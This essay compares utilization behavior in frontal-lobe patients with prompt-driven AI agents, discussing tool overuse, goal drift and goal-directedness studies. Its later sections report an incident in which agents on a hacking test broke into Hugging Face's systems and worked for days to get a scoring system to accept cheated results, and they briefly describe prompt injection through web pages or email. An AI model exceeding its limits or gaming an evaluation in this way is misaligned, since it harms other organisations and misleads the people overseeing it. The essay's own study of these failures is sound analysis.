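It is hard to decide what counts as abnormal in children. Nicpon and colleagues (2004) compared boys with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and matched boys without it. Those with the disorder used objects more often and started sooner, and these two measures best predicted which group a boy was in. The study was meant to test a theory that frontal impairment underlies the disorder, but it assumed that utilization behavior is a sign of frontal impairment, and a restless boy who reaches for things will score highly whatever makes him restless.

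In a 2005 study, Archibald and colleagues had two raters record all of the children's movements and their use of objects. Children with more severe symptoms used the objects more, and the team concluded that hyperactivity might partly be utilization behavior. But the same correlation would appear if the apparent utilization behavior were partly hyperactivity. To separate the two, researchers could tell the children to leave the objects alone and compare those who stop with those who continue.

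A drug-related case is even weaker evidence. *Phendimetrazine* (2007), a short summary in a journal of adverse drug reactions, describes a 23-year-old woman who took this appetite suppressant to lose weight. Five months after she started, someone found her cleaning and tidying a stranger's home. She remembered nothing of the episode and stopped taking the drug on her own. The diagnosis was transient environmental dependency syndrome.

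The mess does not explain how she came to be in a stranger's house, though it could have prompted her to tidy it. She also forgot the episode, whereas the patients in Lhermitte's object tests knew what they had done and gave reasons for it. A period of confusion or a seizure would explain a purposeful but forgotten episode at least as well. A single episode, after which treatment ended, cannot establish that the drug caused it, and it would be unethical to give her the drug again to find out.

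Reversibility alone is not evidence against a frontal cause. Lhermitte's patients sometimes recovered after surgery. In 2011, Spiegel and Lamm described a 29-year-old whose utilization behavior partly improved with the epilepsy drug carbamazepine, although the patient had clear damage to the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes and to the left caudate nucleus.

### How specific the sign is to frontal damage

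Complete, inappropriate use of objects is rare in people without disease of the frontal lobes or the structures connected to them. None of Lhermitte's healthy controls used the objects, nor did anyone with Alzheimer's disease in Ghosh and Dutt's study. The main conflicting evidence comes from Lhermitte's 1986 group, in which ten of the patients with utilization behavior had Alzheimer's disease. Some of them may have had frontotemporal dementia instead, which was harder to recognize at the time, and advanced Alzheimer's disease can also damage the frontal lobes.

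The sign is a much less reliable indicator of damage to the frontal cortex itself. Strokes confined to the thalamus can produce it, and the McGill patients could lose large parts of one frontal lobe without showing it, though some of them did badly on tests of verbal fluency or card sorting. Damage to a circuit that includes the frontal lobes explains these cases better than damage to one area of cortex. The cases also suggest that the damage usually has to be either on both sides, deep, or recent.

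How much a negative test lowers the chance of frontal disease depends on the patients. Suppose that half the people in a clinic have frontal disease and that nobody else ever shows the behavior. At De Renzi's rate of 4 percent, a patient who leaves the objects alone still has a 49 percent chance of having frontal disease, barely lower than before the test. At Ghosh and Dutt's rate of 80 percent, the chance falls to about 17 percent.

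## Whether goals are lost or only fail to govern action

A patient who pours water after the examiner has forbidden it may be doing so for one of three reasons. The patient may have no goal at that moment, and so no reason to resist the carafe. The patient may intend to leave the objects alone, but the sight of the carafe may affect action more strongly than that intention does. Or the patient may have misunderstood the examiner and be acting reasonably on the wrong goal.

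Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed that the goal is missing, while the Angers group's original social hypothesis amounts to saying that the patient has a mistaken goal. Norman and Shallice's theory best fits a goal that is present but outweighed, because their supervisory system works by strengthening one action against competing actions. The theory also allows for a missing goal, though, since a badly damaged supervisory system might have no intention that it could pass on.

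The patients seem to lack a maintained goal, one that keeps guiding behavior when nothing in view calls for it and when other cues compete with it. The MIT Press Reader's *A Tale About the Frontal Lobes as Told by a Neurologist* explains that holding information in mind lets people bridge a gap in time and act on their own intentions, not just on what they sense. According to the article, understanding of how the brain does this took a big step forward in 1971, when Fuster in Los Angeles, and Kubota and Niki in Japan, found cells in the front part of the monkey's frontal lobe that were active while the animal had to remember something it had seen.

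Maintaining a goal during a delay without distractions may be a different ability from acting on it when an object such as a carafe is within reach. A patient could do one but not the other, so a single test won't be enough to tell which of the three conditions a patient is in.

| Test | Goal missing | Goal outweighed | Goal mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the instruction | May recite it correctly | Recites it correctly and may admit to breaking it | Gets it wrong, or recites it correctly but explains it wrongly |
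| Resuming an interrupted task, with its materials out of sight | Does not return to it | Returns once the distracting object is gone | Returns to the task as the patient understood it |
| Waiting alone in an empty room | Does little or nothing | Pursues aims of their own | Pursues aims of their own, or waits because that seems to be what the examiner wants |

Recall is the least useful of these tests because a person can remember a sentence without adopting it as a goal. It mainly helps to identify a mistaken goal.

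An interrupted task is a better test of whether a patient has lost a goal or only fails to act on it. Suppose a patient is copying a drawing when the examiner puts a pack of cards on the desk, and the patient starts to deal. The examiner then removes both the cards and the drawing. If the goal was only outweighed, the patient should ask for the drawing back. The examiner removes the drawing because seeing it may prompt even a patient with no goal to continue copying. The examiner should also vary the length of the interruption, in case the goal was there at first but faded while the patient was dealing.

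An empty room removes the competing cues, but it also removes most reasons to do anything, so a healthy person might just sit there. Asking the patient beforehand to come and find the nurse after five minutes would make the result easier to interpret. Without such a request, the room tests the patient's own goals, whereas the interrupted task tests a goal the examiner has assigned, and a patient might well lose one kind of goal and keep the other.

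Lhermitte's patients became inert when nothing around them prompted an action, which looks like a missing goal. But *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, a clinical review, classifies apathy and abulia (a loss of the will to act) as disorders of initiation, and utilization and imitation behavior as disinhibition. If these are separate problems, a large lesion could cause both, and a patient's inertia in an empty room would not explain why the same patient picks up a glass. However, the review groups symptoms for clinical use, so its categories can't show that the causes are separate.

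### P.G.'s remaining goals

P.G., the 16-year-old girl with incidental utilization, kept some goals of her own. *Spared and impaired cognitive abilities after bilateral frontal damage* (Brazzelli, Colombo and colleagues, 1994) reports that she started activities herself only to satisfy an increased urge to eat and play games. Otherwise she alternated between impulsiveness and apathy, and her behavior left her socially isolated. She used objects constantly and did not react to events that reliably surprise healthy people.

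A general loss of goals would not leave someone with two urges stronger than before. But it matters whether P.G. went looking for food or only ate what she saw. Brazzelli and colleagues call these activities self-motivated, which suggests that she sometimes went looking. She may have lost mainly the goals that no strong urge supports, such as finishing schoolwork or keeping a friend.

Brazzelli and colleagues describe a patient who did well on tests of intelligence and spatial ability, and even on "frontal" tests, which are meant to reveal damage like hers. They stress the contrast between these abilities and her grossly disturbed behavior, and discuss how far a defect of supervisory control could explain it.

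Part of the explanation may be that the examiner in a test supplies the goal and renews it with every question. A game does something similar, because the rules and the other player's move make the next step clear. A girl alone at home on a free afternoon has no such prompts. Her scores show that she could pursue an aim while someone else kept bringing her back to it, but not whether she could have done so unaided. The infection had also largely spared the upper outer surface of her frontal lobes, the part that neurologists usually associate with standard frontal tests.

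P.G.'s case is weaker evidence about why objects rather than goals governed action. She was constantly restless, which would have brought her hands near objects more often. She also had poor memory for events, so she may have forgotten any instruction she broke.

### F.K. and the irrelevant cue

The experiments with F.K., the man with carbon monoxide poisoning, come closer to measuring competition between a goal and a cue. In *Constraints on task-based control of behaviour following frontal lobe damage*, he often chose the item that matched an irrelevant cue instead of the target he was told to find, although he could repeat the instructions. He pointed to his choice and an experimenter recorded it, because teaching him to use the keyboard had proved difficult.

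He made fewer of these mistakes when the gap between the cue and the search was longer, when he paid less attention to the cue, or when the target was harder to discriminate. But he kept making them even when the cue never indicated the target, so occasional usefulness can't explain why he followed it.

The researchers concluded that F.K.'s brain damage made it hard for him to apply his knowledge of the task quickly, so his early responses followed the cue. On this reading, he had the right goal, but it took effect too late. A harder target may have helped by slowing him down. A mistaken or missing goal explains these results poorly. If F.K. had thought his task was to find the item that matched the cue, he should have kept choosing it after a longer interval, unless he had forgotten the cue. If he hadn't been trying to find the target, extra time wouldn't have helped him.

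The cue that misled him was also no longer in front of him. He had remembered it from the previous display, so he could evidently hold information over a short gap, but he held on to the wrong information or gave it too much weight. "Dependence on the environment" therefore doesn't quite describe his problem.

Balani, Soto and Humphreys extended this work in *Separating top-down and bottom-up cueing of attention from response inhibition* (2012). F.K. again had to find a target after seeing a cue, either a word or a visual item. Items related to the cue in meaning or appearance strongly affected his search. The researchers also used color words printed in a different color, as in the Stroop test. When the word "red" appeared in green, for example, F.K. could not name the green, yet his attention went to something green in the display that followed.

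F.K. had therefore registered the color he failed to name, and it influenced his attention strongly enough to direct it but did not control his speech. If green was important to him because he had been asked to name the color, then the request had affected his attention and failed only when he spoke. But colors attract attention anyway, so he might have looked at the green item without any request.

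Balani, Soto and Humphreys proposed two faults, that task goals have too low a priority and that patients have trouble inhibiting a response. With either fault, patients would still have the goal, since a goal must be present to have a low priority.

The two faults should look different in a patient with a carafe. If the problem is priority, the patient starts to pour and doesn't try to stop, because drinking matters more at that moment than the instruction. If the problem is stopping, the patient may realize partway through that the hand is doing the wrong thing and struggle with it. Most descriptions of utilization behavior fit the first pattern, while the second is closer to anarchic hand.

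Other patients with frontal damage share F.K.'s difficulty. In *Dividing the mind*, Soto, Humphreys and Heinke (2006) asked frontal patients and healthy people to memorize an object before each search for a target. When the object reappeared in the search display, it could contain either the target or a distracter. The memorized object affected the patients' searches more. Most frontal patients do not show utilization behavior in the clinic, so this kind of distraction is probably not enough on its own to cause it.

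### What it means to know the instruction

In Besnard and colleagues' 2010 comparison, most of the frontal patients who broke the rule against touching could repeat it. They had therefore heard and remembered it, which excludes the simplest kind of mistaken goal. The finding is still compatible with the Angers group's later idea that a patient may understand the words but be unable to refuse what the situation seems to call for.

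People without utilization behavior can also know what a task requires and fail to do it. *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities* discusses what John Duncan and his colleagues called goal neglect, in which people can report a task's instructions before and after the task but fail to follow some of them during it. Researchers have observed this in patients with frontal damage and in older adults with lower fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

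In Duncan's account, a person must first turn the instructions into goals, then keep everything relevant to those goals available in what he calls a task model. The model has limited capacity, so with more complicated instructions the person is more likely to lose something or give it the wrong weight.

Limited capacity explains verbal generation quite well. The patient has to describe how to post a letter, keep the steps in order and remember not to touch the envelope, and may lose track of that last rule. It explains Lhermitte's second round less well, because his patients only had to follow a very simple instruction to leave the objects alone. Either their capacity was extremely small or something else caused them to fail.

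Duncan's account also explains how a patient can recall an instruction correctly without ever having made it a goal. The patients in Flanagan and colleagues' study who stopped imitating when told to and later started again are more informative. The instruction must have governed their behavior for a while, so they had adopted it as a goal and then either lost it or still had it when the next gesture overrode it.

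When researchers assign patients a task and then distract them, the goal is generally best described as outweighed rather than lost. There is less evidence about patients' own goals, but it suggests that these can be lost. P.G. had few left, and Lhermitte's patients seemed to do little without a prompt. The same patient could plausibly have an outweighed goal during a task and no goal afterward, which would also fit L.E.'s lapses between questions.

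### An argument from preserved skill

Whichever of these is right, the patients' actions are often skillful, and this suggests a more general argument:

1. Patients with utilization behavior perform skilled actions with the steps in the right order.
2. In at least some of these cases, no goal that the patient was maintaining selected the action.
3. If someone can perform an action competently when no maintained goal selected it, competence in that action does not require such a goal.
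4. Competent action therefore does not always require a maintained goal.

The third premise is nearly a truism, so the argument depends on the first two. The second holds whether the patient's goal was missing or outweighed, because in neither case did a goal determine the action. But it would be false if the patient acted on a mistaken goal. For example, a patient who combs their hair because they wrongly think the doctor wants them to is still acting on a goal.

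One clear case of skilled action without a goal would be enough to show that a goal is not always necessary. The best candidate is C.U., who peeled and ate the examiner's apple without being asked. However, he admitted to being "a bit" hungry, so mild hunger could explain why he chose the apple. It is harder to find an aim that would explain why he emptied the experimenter's wallet, but taking cards out of a wallet requires little skill.

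F.K. provides the best measurements of a cue overriding a goal, but his case does not support the first premise. He also shows action disorganization, so his everyday skills did not survive intact. Giving F.K.'s search task to a patient like C.U. would show whether cues also override goals in someone whose skills are preserved.

The second premise also concerns only how the action is selected. Each step of filling a glass or hanging a picture may still have its own goal. This is consistent with the argument, because a goal that begins and ends with the action did not make the patient choose that action over sitting still.

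### Three objections

One objection is that the patients learned these skills while their goals were intact. Someone who can pour a glass of water learned to do it as a child, because they were thirsty or wanted to please a parent, and corrected the spills because they mattered. The skill the examiner sees would then be a product of goals the patient had decades earlier. This fits well with Ghosh and Dutt's finding that patients' actions mostly matched their old habits.

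This objection is sound, but it concerns how people acquire a skill, and the argument is about how they use it. A person can ride a bicycle without still having the wish that made them learn. Researchers could test whether acquiring a skill requires goals by teaching patients to work an unfamiliar gadget and seeing whether they later use it unprompted. Even if the patients did, this would not show that people can acquire a skill without goals, because the teacher would have supplied the goal and corrected the errors during training.

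A more damaging objection is that the episodes are short and the materials stay in view. Pouring a drink takes seconds, and peeling an apple takes a minute or two. The patient can see how full the glass is and hardly needs to remember anything. A maintained goal is most useful when the next step has to be done in another room or on another day.

Suppose, for illustration, that at each step of a task a patient has a 5 percent chance of turning to some other object, and no goal to bring them back. They would finish a five-step task about 77 percent of the time, but a hundred-step task, such as shopping for a dinner and cooking it, only about once in 170 attempts. A patient equally skilled at every step could therefore usually get a drink of water but would almost never manage to make dinner. P.G.'s life outside the test room is consistent with this, and nothing in the cases suggests that a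 person can organize a week by responding to cues alone.

The remaining objection is that many of these patients are not intellectually intact. Lhermitte, Pillon and Serdaru held that a loss of intellectual control was necessary for the behavior. If so, the odd choice of action might come from general confusion, and a confused patient may have many mistaken goals that nobody asked about. The second premise would then be much harder to defend.

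The cases of P.G. and C.U. are the best evidence against attributing utilization behavior to intellectual decline. Brazzelli and colleagues describe P.G. as free of dementia, and Boccardi and colleagues report that C.U.'s severe utilization behavior was eventually "unaccompanied by psychometric signs of frontal involvement." This implies that C.U. had shown such signs earlier, so intellectual decline may have helped to start the behavior, but it can't have sustained it. Group studies also weigh against this explanation, because they found no clear relation between utilization behavior and performance on executive tests.

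Lhermitte's group could answer that these tests do not measure intellectual control, and that a man who reads out the contents of someone else's wallet has plainly lost it. But this defense would make the claim nearly empty, since the utilization behavior would be the only evidence for the loss that is supposed to explain it.

People can carry out a familiar action of several steps in the right order even when they did not choose it to serve a goal they were maintaining, at least for a few minutes and with the materials in front of them. Performing such an action well is therefore poor evidence of what someone is trying to achieve. An observer learns more by removing the materials or giving the person a reason to stop.

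### Autonomy and free will

Lhermitte's description of the syndrome as a disorder of personal autonomy needs a similar qualification. If autonomy means being able to act on one's own aims despite prompts from one's surroundings, the object tests show that patients lose some of it, but not that they lose all of it. One man refused the make-up kit, P.G. pursued her food and games, and four of the five patients who used objects in Flanagan and colleagues' study stopped when the clinician told them to. Lhermitte himself called utilization behavior a voluntary decision, which is hard to reconcile with a complete loss of autonomy.

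Iaccarino and colleagues quote Assal's view that the syndrome is interesting mainly because it bears directly on autonomy and free will, and Besnard and colleagues also relate utilization behavior to both concepts. The cases show that an action can look chosen when an object, such as a carafe, has triggered it. The difference between triggered and chosen actions appears when circumstances change. Most of Lhermitte's patients continued using the objects even after he told them to stop, whereas none of his healthy controls used them. The cases do not show that everyone's actions are triggered in this way, and they give no estimate of how often this happens in healthy people.

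How utilization behavior bears on free will also depends on what "free will" means. Some philosophers hold that a free choice must not be fully determined by earlier causes. Utilization behavior is irrelevant to that question, since a lesion can weaken a person's control whether or not the healthy brain is deterministic. Others hold that people act freely when they can recognize reasons and act on them. On this view, C.U. had a specific and testable deficit, because he recognized that the wallet belonged to someone else and that this was a good reason to leave it alone, but kept taking out the cards.

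## Comparison with prompt-driven AI systems

Some AI systems also respond skillfully to whatever is in front of them, and it is often unclear whether any lasting goal guides what they do. A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Its context is all the text it can work from at a given moment. The prompt is the part of the context that people write to start the model. It usually consists of a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the company that deploys the model, followed by the user's messages.

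Developers make a language-model agent by connecting a model to software tools, such as web search or a share-trading program, and letting it take a series of actions to carry out a task. The software adds the result of each action to the model's context, and the model then produces the next action.

No published study seems to have compared prompt-driven AI systems with patients who show utilization behavior, so the comparison below is untested. Researchers have mostly compared models with people who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disturbed different layers of a model and gave it the picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that such patients take. They had already linked lesions to errors using data from about 200 patients per test, so they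 could predict a lesion from the model's errors. In about two thirds of the conditions, the predicted lesion matched the real lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance. But any set of human-like errors should produce such a match, whatever caused them, so this is weak evidence that the model is organized like a brain.

The parallel with aphasia is also disputed. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites one group that reproduced individual patients' errors by damaging a model, and another that concluded damaged models' errors do not genuinely resemble aphasia.

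*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (2025) offers the nearest comparison with frontal damage. The researchers gave three models the Wisconsin card-sorting test and told them to act as if they had impaired goal maintenance, inhibition or updating. All three models did worse, especially when simulating impaired inhibition. However, the models were following instructions when they acted impaired, whereas most of Lhermitte's patients disobeyed the instructions they were given.

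### Roles and tools

In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, argued in the essay *Simulators* that a model trained only to predict text is better understood as a simulator than as an agent. It can produce many characters, each with its own apparent goals, and the prompt determines which one appears. In 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing the parts that a conversation suggests. This description would also fit A.D., who took on the role of a barman when a stranger ordered a cocktail. But developers have since trained models much more heavily to complete tasks, so an account based on text prediction alone may no longer fit them well.

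Even so, the mere presence of a tool can change what a model takes its job to be. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. They asked each question once with no tool and once with a tool from the same subject area that could not answer it. The share of correct answers fell from 98.2 to 63.5 percent, but the models differed greatly:

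| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Llama comes closest to utilization behavior, since it called a useless tool on three quarters of the questions. Flash-Lite called the tool only 39 times but answered 383 questions wrongly, so at least 344 of its wrong answers came without a call. For example, it could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. This is more like a patient taking on a role suggested by a room than a patient drinking from a glass because it is there.

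The reply may also have been a reasonable guess about what the company deploying the model wanted. A company that supplies only a weather tool may well want a weather service, much as a doctor who silently hands over a glass may want the patient to drink. When Paturi and colleagues added one sentence about the tool's scope to the system prompt, Flash-Lite's score rose to 64.4 percent. That fits a misunderstanding better than a reply triggered by the tool's mere presence. But the model still failed on more than a third of the questions it could answer, so the added sentence removed only part of the effect.

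None of these six models was among the most capable by September 2026, and two were hardly affected. The table is therefore evidence that a cue can have this effect, but not that language models in general depend on cues.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested some stronger models. When every available tool was irrelevant to the question, leading models still called one 19.8 percent of the time on average, and models with openly available weights did so 37.5 percent of the time. On easy arithmetic, GPT-5.2 made about one tool call per ten questions, while DeepSeek-V3.2 made almost one per question.

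Zeng and colleagues also found that most models answered easy questions less accurately with tools than without. Part of this drop may be an artifact of how they defined easy questions, which were those the model got right at least half the time without tools. Some questions will have met that threshold by luck, and the model would tend to do worse on them in a retest, even without tools.

### Knowing that a tool is unnecessary

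A patient who repeats the instruction and then pours the water has the information, but it does not control the action. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim to have found something similar in six models from the Qwen and Llama families in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. The models used tools freely even when they did not need them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

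Sun and colleagues then recorded each model's hidden state, the internal numbers from which it computes its next word, just before it replied. They trained a simple classifier on these numbers to predict whether the model would fail the task without a tool. Given one task that needed the tool and one that did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time. It also did well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was not relying on difficulty alone.

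The title's claim that the agents "already know" goes further than this. The classifier needed 900 labeled examples to extract the information, and the result does not show that the model could have used it in the same way. The models also had no instruction to avoid tools in the default condition, so unnecessary calls were wasteful but, unlike the patients' behavior in Lhermitte's second round, did not violate instructions.

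A small intervention did change the behavior. When the classifier predicted that a tool was unnecessary, Sun and colleagues began the model's reply for it with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." When it predicted that a tool was necessary, they inserted a sentence saying the opposite. Tool calls fell by 38 percent, while accuracy fell by only 1.7 percent. The inserted sentence worked a little like an intention supplied from outside, but also like a cue, since models tend to continue consistently from what they appear to have written.

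### Drifting from an assigned goal

These experiments mostly use short tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested longer ones by making agents portfolio managers in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt set the agent's goal, which was either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other goal but contained no order to switch.

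They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing the agent's investments under pressure with those it made without pressure. If it normally put 80 percent of its budget into suitable shares but only 60 percent under pressure, the score was 0.2. Agents with a plainly worded goal of maximizing profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more forceful prompt, with this as the agent's only goal, reduced drift substantially in every model.

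In a harder version, the agent pursued another goal temporarily and then had to return to its main goal. Most agents drifted more the longer the first phase had lasted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with almost no drift even after 64 rounds.

To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. This caused much less drift, so the distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They also replaced the agents' earlier replies with nonsense, and the agents did worse the more nonsense their context contained. The researchers took this as a sign that agents copy the pattern of their own past behavior, but called the evidence only suggestive. If they are right, the drift resembles imitation behavior more than utilization behavior, except that the agent imitates itself.

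*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the pressure test with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models did much better than earlier agents, and all of them kept to their goal for 30 rounds with only minor fluctuations. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, many continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. All the agents inherited the same record of drift, so a different record might have produced different rates.

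The goal an agent states helps to distinguish kinds of failure. In Arike and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini usually named the wrong goal at the end, which suggests that the assigned one had been replaced. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents identified the right goal but followed it only partly, spending new money on the right shares while keeping the wrong ones they already held. In these cases, other influences seem more likely to have outweighed the goal than replaced it, although an agent may also have thought that the instruction applied only to new purchases. GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently once the prompt stated that the goal covered existing holdings, so ambiguity explains at least some of the failures.

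### Agents that persist

The comparison is weakest for long tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reports in its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) that current agents can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. If every step carries the same risk, an agent that finishes a thousand-step task half the time has only about a 0.07 percent chance of going permanently off course at each step. Such an agent must either resist distractions very well or recover from them.

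Finishing a task does not prove that an agent maintained a goal. Many agents keep a to-do list or run a program that reports which parts of the work are still failing. These can prompt each next step, much as an examiner's questions kept P.G. on task. An agent that wrote its own list is arguably directing its work, at least partly, but removing the list would show how much the agent depended on it.

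Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate an agent's persistence from its ability. They defined goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measured it as

$$GD=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

where *R* is the agent's average result, *R₀* is the result of acting at random, and *R_c* is the result it should get if it used its abilities fully. Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choice gives 15 cm, full use of its measuring skill would give 16.8 cm, and it actually averages 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 divided by 1.8, or about 0.67. A clumsy agent that does its best can therefore score higher than a skilled one that is careless.

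Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. The models measured blocks carefully when measuring was the whole task, but took fewer measurements when it was one step in building a tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once before moving on. No object triggered this lapse, so it resembles apathy or haste more than utilization behavior.

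In one task, the environment replaced an agent's action with a random one 20 percent of the time and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still showed very high goal-directedness. This is evidence against extreme distractibility, but the passages were a weaker temptation than a full carafe because they didn't suggest an action.

A stronger example of persistence comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents took less than four hours to find a general way to cheat, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results.

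The agents kept working toward a good score for days after their first attempts failed, and went beyond the limits set for them. None of the patients did anything comparable, and this behavior is hard to describe as a response to the nearest object. But the agents had the test in their context from the start, and their goal seems to have come from it, although nobody had asked them to pursue it by these means. They could also remind one another of the objective, so the group may have been more persistent than any one agent would have been alone.

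It is uncertain what they were trying to achieve. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* follows OpenAI's account and describes the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test. Greenblatt's summary emphasizes the effort to deceive the scoring system. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to study the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

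### Whether errors are systematic

If agents pursued unintended goals, one might expect them to go wrong in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same questions repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. They divided the errors into bias, the part that is the same on every attempt, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

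$$\text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}}$$

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, even among attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

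On the programming tasks, each software test counts as 1 if the model's code passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes a test with probability *p*, the error on that test is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, is *p*. A test the model passes 80 percent of the time therefore has an incoherence of 0.8, and one it never passes has an incoherence of 0. High incoherence on a programming test thus means that the model can succeed but does so unreliably, not that it acts at random.

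The result also doesn't settle whether agents have goals or respond to cues. A patient who puts on every pair of glasses he is given makes the same mistake each time, without any lasting aim. An agent controlled by a cue should make consistent errors as long as the cue stays the same. An agent with a firm goal might still fail inconsistently because it can't carry out a long plan. In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward a target. Larger models learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

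Hägele and colleagues caution that they assume the training objectives matched what the developers wanted. If training rewards the wrong thing, more capable models could come to pursue it consistently, and most of their error would be systematic. The Hugging Face incident may be an example, since the agents seem to have pursued the score instead of the ability it was meant to measure.

### Captured by a tool or serving an aim

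Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a sales report. The agent also has an email tool, and after writing the summary, it sends the summary to the sales team without being asked. The presence of the tool may have triggered the action. The agent may instead have been pursuing a lasting aim, such as getting the team to act on the report, or it may have assumed that the user wanted the summary sent.

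METR's June report rates incidents partly by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. That is useful for judging how serious an incident was, but not for choosing between these explanations. C.U. knew that the wallet belonged to someone else, but that does not show that he had a plan for the cards.

Changing the situation is more informative, as it was with the patients:

| Change | Captured by the tool | Pursuing a lasting aim | Misreading the request |
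|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the email tool but leave a shared folder | Stops after the summary | Puts the summary in the folder | Puts the summary in the folder |
| Add a calendar tool that is equally prominent | Often books a meeting instead | Still sends the summary | Still sends the summary |
| Interrupt with another task while the email tool is hidden | Forgets about sending | Looks for a way to send it afterwards | Sends it afterwards or asks how |
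| State that nobody else should see the summary | Sometimes sends it anyway | May look for a way around the order | Does not send it |

The shared folder is the most important part of the first test because, if nothing replaces the email tool, the agent will stop sending emails whatever its reason for sending them. Paturi and colleagues removed a tool while keeping the question the same, which shows that the tool mattered, but they were not studying whether an agent would reach the same result by another route.

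The competing tool has to be useless for getting the team to act, and a meeting invitation might serve that aim. A tool for ordering office supplies would be better, but the system is less likely to call it after reading a sales report. Researchers would need to measure beforehand how often each tool on its own prompts an unnecessary call.

Interrupting an agent is harder than interrupting a person, because everything it has written may remain in its context. If it has already written "I will email this to the team," that sentence can prompt it to resume. Researchers should run one version of the test that keeps this sentence and another that deletes it. If the agent returns to the task only when the sentence remains, its plan is stored in the written record. It could still be a real plan, since people write reminders too.

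Everitt and colleagues' falling-tower test uses a simpler form of interruption. An agent builds a tower from 15 blocks, and the tower collapses when it reaches a certain height. The agent can then rebuild it or give up. The models that were more goal-directed on other tasks generally rebuilt more, except for the Gemini models. But the fallen blocks and the instruction remain in the context, so rebuilding does not require a goal that lasts without prompting.

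The last row of the table distinguishes a misunderstanding from a lasting aim only if the agent looks for a way around the order. An agent with its own aim may still stop because it gives more weight to obeying the user. The difference would then matter little in practice, as long as the agent continued to give obedience more weight.

Researchers can return a language model agent to exactly the same point, change one thing and run it again hundreds of times, which nobody could do with L.E. or C.U. If the agent sends the email in 30 percent of 200 runs, researchers can remove the email tool and run it another 200 times. If it then uses the shared folder about as often as it had sent the email, it was probably trying to reach the team. If it uses the folder in only 2 percent of runs, the email tool itself was probably the trigger. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a difference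 of more than about nine percentage points.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A patient with utilization behavior has lost some of the control he had before the illness, and his family can describe how he used to behave around objects such as glasses and candles. A language model has no such healthy baseline. When it calls a useless tool, its developers may never have trained it to leave the tool alone. Calling its behavior a "deficit" therefore requires another standard, such as its instructions or the behavior of a better model.

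Goals and cues also reach a model through the same channel, because the system prompt, the user's request, web pages and tool outputs are all parts of one context. A patient, by contrast, hears the doctor's order, sees the carafe and may have wishes that come from neither. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but this doesn't always work. When Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message immediately afterwards, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while several other models usually followed the user.

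This shared channel makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides an instruction in a web page or email that the agent will read. The agent may then carry out the instruction as though its user had given it. A hidden command is more like a false order from the examiner than a carafe, because it states what to do. Some agents can resist such text, but they have to recognize from the context that it lacks authority.

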